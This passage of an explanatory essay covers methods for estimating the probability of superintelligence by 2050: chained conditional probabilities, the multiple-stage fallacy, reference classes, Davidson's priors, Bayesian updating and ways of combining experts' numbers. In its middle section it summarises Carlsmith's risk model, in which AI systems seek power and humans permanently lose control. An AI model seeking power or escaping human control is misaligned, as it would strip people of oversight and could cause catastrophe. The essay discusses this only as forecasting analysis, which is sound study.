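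- There is enough headroom for AI to go far beyond those experts, given that it has matched them.
- AI gets that far within ten years of matching them, given both earlier steps.

She gives these 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6. If all three happen, superintelligence exists by 2050, so the probability of getting there by this route is

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.32.

A believer in rapid progress might say 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, which multiply to about 0.68. Someone with a different estimate can see where they disagree by substituting these figures for her own, one at a time.

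| Step | Her figure | His figure | Her total if she adopts only this figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best experts by 2040 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.49 |
| There is enough headroom | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| AI gets there within ten years | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.43 |

For these two people, the date of expert-level AI matters most and headroom hardly matters, so they would gain little from arguing about the limits of intelligence. But someone who puts headroom at 0.3, because he thinks people are already near the limit in most fields, gets 0.11 even with her other two figures.

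Her 0.32 leaves out some ways superintelligence could still arrive in time. AI might match the experts in 2043 and be far beyond them by 2049. If she gives 0.15 to expert-level AI arriving between 2041 and 2050, 0.9 to headroom and 0.35 to AI crossing the gap in the few years left, this path adds about 0.05. AI might also match the experts in 2030 and take 15 years to pull far ahead, which could add another 0.02. Her full answer is then about 0.39. She must also allow for wars, bans and voluntary pauses in her 0.6 for the first step. Otherwise, her answer assumes that none of these slows AI down.

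### When multiplying misleads

Someone who splits the route into ten steps and gives each one 0.8 gets 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. She thinks every step is likely and concludes that the result is unlikely. The calculation is correct only if 0.8 is her credence in each step *given that all the earlier steps have happened*, and that credence should usually rise along the way. If AI has passed seven tests that she doubted it would pass, she has probably been underestimating it, and should expect more of it on the eighth. Suppose she starts at 4/5 and each success raises her credence in the next step to 5/6, then 6/7, and so on. Most of the numbers cancel:

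4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 × … × 13/14 = 4/14 ≈ 0.29.

Yudkowsky calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. The page *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance of passing each. By late March, Trump had passed four. By Silver's figures, he had at most a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 75 percent. A low forecast in August may have been reasonable, since Trump surprised many people. But Silver apparently didn't imagine how much his view of Trump would change after Trump had passed four stages.

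The page describes several other errors. People tend to choose middling probabilities, so adding stages lowers the answer, which gives a sceptic a motive to add more. People also forget that it may be possible to bypass a stage. For example, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never took place. Yudkowsky concludes that the approach is "a doomed methodology" and says he has never used it.

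That advice goes too far, because multiplying is correct if each probability is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened, and some outcomes do depend on many conditions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report that uses the method. He adds that forecasting the conclusion directly, or in very few steps, can hide how many conditions it depends on.

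Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Only the first concerns capability. He gave a 65 percent chance that people would be able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI that beats the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy and hacking, and that also plans and understands power. He gave an 80 percent chance that there would be strong incentives to build such systems, and a 40 percent chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. The last three steps were that some of these systems would seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 percent), that this would grow until nearly all humans permanently lose control (40 percent), and that this loss would be an existential catastrophe (95 percent). The product is about 5 percent.

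To check whether the method was misleading him, he rewrote the argument in three steps and also reversed it so that each step described things going well. He admitted that this was a weak test because he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also warned that multiplying the steps' probabilities left out other routes to catastrophe. His answer ranged from about 1 to 40 percent when he tried low and high figures for every step, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent.

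In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares supplied his own figures for the three-step version.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe systems disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
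| All three | About 5% | About 77% |

If Carlsmith adopted Soares's figure for capability and kept his other figures, his total probability of catastrophe would rise only from 4.6 to 6 percent. Two people can disagree widely about catastrophe while nearly agreeing about what AI will be able to do, and nobody could tell this from their totals without seeing the steps. Soares said, though, that he had a somewhat different kind of AI system in mind.

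The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns against the reverse mistake, which is to list many routes to an outcome and combine their probabilities. A forecaster who imagines ten independent ways to reach superintelligence and gives each one 5 percent gets 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If each should be 2 percent, the total falls to about 18 percent. People find it hard to tell 2 percent from 5 percent, so an estimate built from many routes is no more reliable than one built from many stages.

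A forecaster can guard against both mistakes by also estimating the probability that the event won't happen. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asks what would have to go wrong rather than what it would take to reach a safe state, and that this choice may have pushed estimates down. A forecaster of superintelligence can similarly ask what would keep AI from going far beyond the best experts before 2051. If she put the probability of superintelligence at 0.39 but gives all the obstacles she can think of a combined probability of only 0.4 of preventing it, her two answers leave 0.21 unexplained, and she should look again at both.

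### Where the inputs come from

One source for a probability is a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to be a guide. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Scott Alexander does something like this in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. He says that in many fields AI went from worse than a child to expert level in a few years, and that going from expert to top genius should take less time because the gap is smaller. He cites chess and go, where machines could beat everyone soon after they could beat any professionals.

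A sceptic can choose a different reference class, such as technologies that enthusiasts expected to transform everything within a few decades. That class would include many disappointments and suggest a much lower probability. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, say the choice always ultimately depends on the analyst's intuition. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could group an exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. They think the problem is much worse for AI, and that we can learn nothing from past events about the chance of developing superintelligence.

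Using several reference classes and seeing how far their answers differ is better than picking one. The answers will probably differ widely because, as the blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, past data are mostly unreliable in the range that matters. All the data on general AI come from systems that fall short of the best experts in many fields, and a trend that has held for these systems may not continue for more capable ones.

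Another source is how long people have already been trying. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned only how much effort went into it and that it hadn't yet succeeded. He defined success as AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human at no greater cost, which is close to the first step in the example.

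Laplace's rule of succession gives one answer. After 64 years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66, and the chance of success within 16 years, by 2036, is about 20 percent. But the rule assumes that researchers in 1956 had an even chance of succeeding in their first year, which Davidson considers far too high. He replaces that 1/2 with a figure taken from broad reference classes, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field is trying to build. He favours something between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. If the chance in the first year was 1/*X*, then in the simplest version of his model the chance of success within the next *k* years, after *n* years of failure, is

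*k*/(*X* + *n* + *k* − 1).

| Chance in the first year | Success within 16 years, as seen in 1956 | Success within 16 years, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Anyone who starts with a low figure expects the 64 failures and so learns very little from them. Davidson therefore says that the long wait for human-level AI is not strong evidence that it is still far off. When he counted growth in computing power instead of years, his central estimate for 2036 rose to 15 percent, because he expected that growth to be fast. After combining several versions and giving a 10 percent weight to the possibility that nobody can build such AI, he settled on 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent for 2036.

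A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of the model, calls the model useless because there was never a clear "first trial" with its own probability. Davidson replies that the trials are only a convenient way to spread credence over how much effort the job will take, and that nobody has to believe in them literally. This answers the objection to the mathematics, but he admits that the choice of 1/300 still rests on judgement.

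His model is useful for showing how strong other evidence must be to support a forecast. By the end of 2026 there had been 71 years without success. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the formula gives under 4 percent for the 14 years to the end of 2040, whereas the forecaster in the example said 60 percent. For her figure to be justified, what she knows about AI's current abilities must be about 40 times as likely if expert-level AI is coming by 2040 as if it isn't. If she starts from 15 percent, the figure Davidson got by counting computing power, it needs to be only eight or nine times as likely. Someone impressed by AI's progress in mathematics and programming might accept either ratio.

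Models are the third source. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid that nobody has ever seen strike, because they have records of thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency. The models of AI improving AI have much weaker foundations, though they can still organise a guess. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the feedback is strong enough to speed itself up. She gives 0.9 to AI crossing the gap within ten years if it is, and 0.3 if it isn't. Her figure for the third step is then

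0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about this step. Erdil told Patel that the evidence isn't good enough for high confidence in strong feedback.

If she is unsure of the inputs, she can use ranges. Suppose she can't decide between 0.3 and 0.9 for either the first or the third step, and keeps 0.9 for headroom. The four possible products are 0.08, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.73. Their average is still 0.32, though three of the four are lower. Bates did a similar exercise for catastrophe in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* and concluded that averages mislead, since most combinations of inputs gave a risk below the average. But a person's credence in the event is the average, because the high case counts in proportion to how likely it is. If the two uncertain steps are always both low or both high, only the products 0.08 and 0.73 remain, and the average rises to 0.41.

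### Changing the number

When new evidence arrives, the forecaster can update her probability with Bayes' rule. She converts the probability into odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how likely the evidence was if superintelligence is coming by 2050 divided by how likely it was if it isn't. For example, a probability of 0.32 is odds of about 0.47 to 1. If the evidence is twice as likely if superintelligence is coming by 2050, the odds become about 0.94 to 1 and the probability rises to about 0.48.

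The rule also requires lowering a probability when expected news doesn't come, which people forget more easily. Suppose she thought there was a 60 percent chance of hearing this news if superintelligence is coming and a 30 percent chance otherwise. If the news had not come, her credence should have fallen to about 0.22. Someone who raises her number at every sign of progress but never lowers it after a year without one isn't following the rule.

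The hard part is choosing the ratio, especially for a partly redacted report like METR's on Anthropic. The reader can't judge what she hasn't seen. She can ask how likely METR was to publish these conclusions in each kind of world, and how far she trusts METR to have read the hidden evidence correctly. Suppose that, if METR read it correctly, the report had a 60 percent chance of appearing in a world where superintelligence is coming and 20 percent in a world where it isn't, a ratio of 3. If METR misread it, the report had a 40 percent chance in both. With 70 percent trust in METR, the ratio is

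(0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4)/(0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 2.1.

With only 50 percent trust it is about 1.7. So doubts about the hidden evidence shrink the update without removing it.

The redactions may mean little, because a company has commercial reasons to hide how it trains its models whether or not the results are alarming. They would be evidence only if Anthropic were more likely to cut material in one kind of world than in the other, and it is easy to invent reasons for either. Outsiders without such a report are worse off. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that companies may be reluctant to share figures on how much of their research AI does, and that guessing from indirect signs would be far less reliable.

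The forecaster can easily count such a report twice. If she had already read METR's findings when she chose 0.6 for the third step, that number takes them into account. If she then reads that several forecasters moved their dates earlier because of METR, she learns how they interpret the report, but she hasn't found several new pieces of evidence.

She should also apply the evidence only to the steps it concerns. METR's findings bear on how soon AI reaches expert level and how quickly it improves after that, but hardly at all on headroom. Applying a likelihood ratio of 2 to the third step alone raises that step from 0.6 to 0.75 and the total from 0.32 to about 0.41. Applying it to the first step as well raises the total to about 0.51, but this is justified only if the report is that informative about both steps.

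### Other people's numbers

Other people's probability estimates are evidence too, though experts often disagree. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, a quarter put the chance of human extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1 percent or less, the median answer was 10 percent, and a quarter said 25 percent or more. Richard Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything and asks what a non-expert is supposed to do with such numbers.

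Suppose a sceptic gives superintelligence 1 percent and a believer gives it 90 percent. The plain average is 45.5 percent. The main alternative is to average the odds instead, by multiplying them and taking the square root, which gives their geometric mean. The sceptic's odds are 1/99 and the believer's are 9, so the combined odds are

√(1/99 × 9) ≈ 0.30,

which is a probability of about 23 percent. The choice of method has halved the answer.

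The plain average is right if one of the two people has the correct probability and you have no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of one expert who says 1 percent and another who says 10 percent. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability is half of 1 percent plus half of 10 percent, or 5.5 percent. Averaging the log odds gives about 3.2 percent, which is too low in this situation.

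The geometric mean is easier to defend when everyone is working on the same problem and each person's answer contains some information. In 2014, the statistician Ville Satopää and his colleagues found that the geometric mean was more accurate than the plain average across 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 questions about world politics. It also gives the same result whether a group combines its answers before or after seeing new evidence. If the sceptic and the believer both see evidence with a ratio of 2, they move to about 2 percent and 95 percent, and the geometric mean of their odds doubles, just as one person's odds would. The plain average of their new answers is 48 percent, but if they had averaged their original answers to 45.5 percent and then updated on the evidence, they would have reached 63 percent.

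But the geometric mean is very sensitive to extreme answers. If the sceptic says 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the plain average hardly changes, while the geometric mean drops from 23 percent to about 3. If he says zero, the result is zero whatever everyone else says. This sensitivity is desirable if he knows something the others don't, but it is a serious fault if he typed the first small number that came to mind. People's very low probabilities depend heavily on the format of the question, so it would be rash to let one of them determine the result.

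For superintelligence, the plain average often seems the better choice, at least between camps. Someone who gives it 1 percent may think that no mind can understand things humans can't, while someone who gives it 90 percent may think that AI will soon be redesigning itself. These views are incompatible, and a compromise between them would describe neither. Within a camp, where people share a view of the world and differ over details, the geometric mean makes more sense. The estimates also don't need equal weight, and a reader who trusts the sceptic twice as much as the believer would get a weighted average of about 31 percent.

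Alexander says openly on Astral Codex Ten that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project. Within that group, he prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones, partly because he can't fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow AI research. He also gives some probability to very late dates in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

His figures provide a check on the example. He gives a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and 75 percent by 2045, which suggests about 64 percent by 2040. Multiplying that by his 50 percent for "Bostromian" superintelligence within the following ten years gives 0.32, the same as the invented estimate. The match is mostly luck, because his starting point is easier to reach than parity with the best experts, and his end point requires vast achievements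 as well as ability.

### The case against a single number

Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody should base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and much of their argument also applies to superintelligence. They say that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past cases, a model that both accept, or a record of good judgement. They find no suitable past cases and no adequate model, and call the remaining estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the experts' high estimates were at least 100 times the superforecasters' low ones, even though the two groups had months to persuade each other.

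A good record can't justify such estimates, they argue. One forecaster might always know the true probability, while another is just as good but never goes below 1 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the first would score better, you would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. A person could therefore overestimate the probability of every rare disaster by a factor of a thousand and still have an excellent record.

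Their other argument is political. A government that restricts what people may build has to be able to explain why, and a reasonable opponent doesn't have to accept "a forecaster said 10 percent" as an explanation. They don't claim that putting a probability on a unique event is wrong in principle, and they don't object to private companies or academics doing so.

The point about rare disasters concerns errors among tiny probabilities, so it has little force against someone who gives superintelligence 32 percent. The missing reference class is a bigger problem for her. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI milestones if the event is clearly defined, because forecasters can build a record on them. They even agreed with forecasters on the website Metaculus who gave "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 a 96 percent chance. But they pointed out that the question defined parity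 as passing graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, a test they considered too weak to matter much. By their standard, the first step of the example could be a respectable forecast if someone defined it well enough. Nobody has a record of forecasting events like those in the other two steps.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who has been right, and that they can be used alongside scenario planning. Accountability works best for forecasts that resolve soon, so this argument defends a probability for a 2028 milestone better than one for 2050. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised an objection that is harder to answer, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk if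 the probabilities are so unreliable.

Someone who declines to give a probability still has to make decisions that depend on it. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would save $10 billion if superintelligence arrives by 2050. Paying for it makes sense if the probability is above 10 percent. A minister who refuses to pay is acting as though the probability is lower, even if she has never said so. For this decision, she only needs to know whether the probability is above 10 percent, so the difference between 32 and 68 percent doesn't matter.

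Some philosophers hold that a person with little evidence should have an imprecise credence, a set of probabilities such as everything from 10 to 70 percent. A range can distinguish a guess about superintelligence from a 50 percent credence that a fair coin will land heads, which thousands of tosses support. If both are given as 50 percent, they look identical. Someone with a range of 10 to 70 percent would pay less than 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if superintelligence arrives, sell it for more than 70 cents, and do neither in between. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a forecaster's real belief about such questions tends to be a wide range, even though scoring rules treat it as one value.

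The philosopher Adam Elga objected in 2010 that using probability ranges leads to bad decisions. Suppose someone offers you a bet that loses $10 if superintelligence arrives and wins $15 if it doesn't, then a second bet that wins $15 if it arrives and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees you $5. But if your range is 10 to 70 percent, each bet on its own looks bad at one end of the range, so you could turn down both and miss the guaranteed $5. Defenders of ranges answer that a sensible person who knows both bets are coming will consider them together, as a single plan.

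Ranges have practical faults too. Their end points are as arbitrary as a single number, since nobody can say why the lower one is 10 percent rather than 7. Evidence may not narrow them, since a likelihood ratio of 2 moves a range of 10 to 70 percent to about 18 to 82 percent, which is slightly wider. And a range from 1 to 99 percent is safe from criticism only because it excludes almost nothing. It seems best to give one number for use in decisions and a range to show what other estimates would have been reasonable. Carlsmith did something similar when he gave 5 percent and then said that other inputs took him from 1 to 40 percent.

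RAND's analysis suggests that governments could prepare for several AI futures without first agreeing how likely each one is, as military planners do for a war over Taiwan. Governments would also agree in advance on signs that should make them reconsider, such as AI completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Choosing such signs before the news arrives is useful to an individual as well, because it makes the news harder to explain away.

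Someone who hears a credence in superintelligence, or wants to state one, can check five things:

- **Event.** Which humans must AI outperform, by how much and in how many fields? Does it have to achieve more, or only think better?
- **Date.** Is it by 2050, ever, or within so many years of human-level AI?
- **Condition.** Does the number assume that human-level AI arrives, or that nobody slows AI down?
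- **Main reasons.** Which step contributes most to the answer, and does its figure come from past cases, a model or someone else's opinion?
- **What would change it.** Which result expected in the next few years would raise the number, which would lower it, and by roughly how much?

The forecaster in the example could say that she sees a 39 percent chance that AI will be far better than the best experts in virtually every field by the end of 2050, allowing for possible pauses. Her number depends mainly on whether AI matches those experts by 2040. She would go above 50 percent if AI were doing most AI research without people by 2029 and the pace were still rising. She would go below 25 percent if AI had almost stopped improving by then at work that nobody can check quickly.
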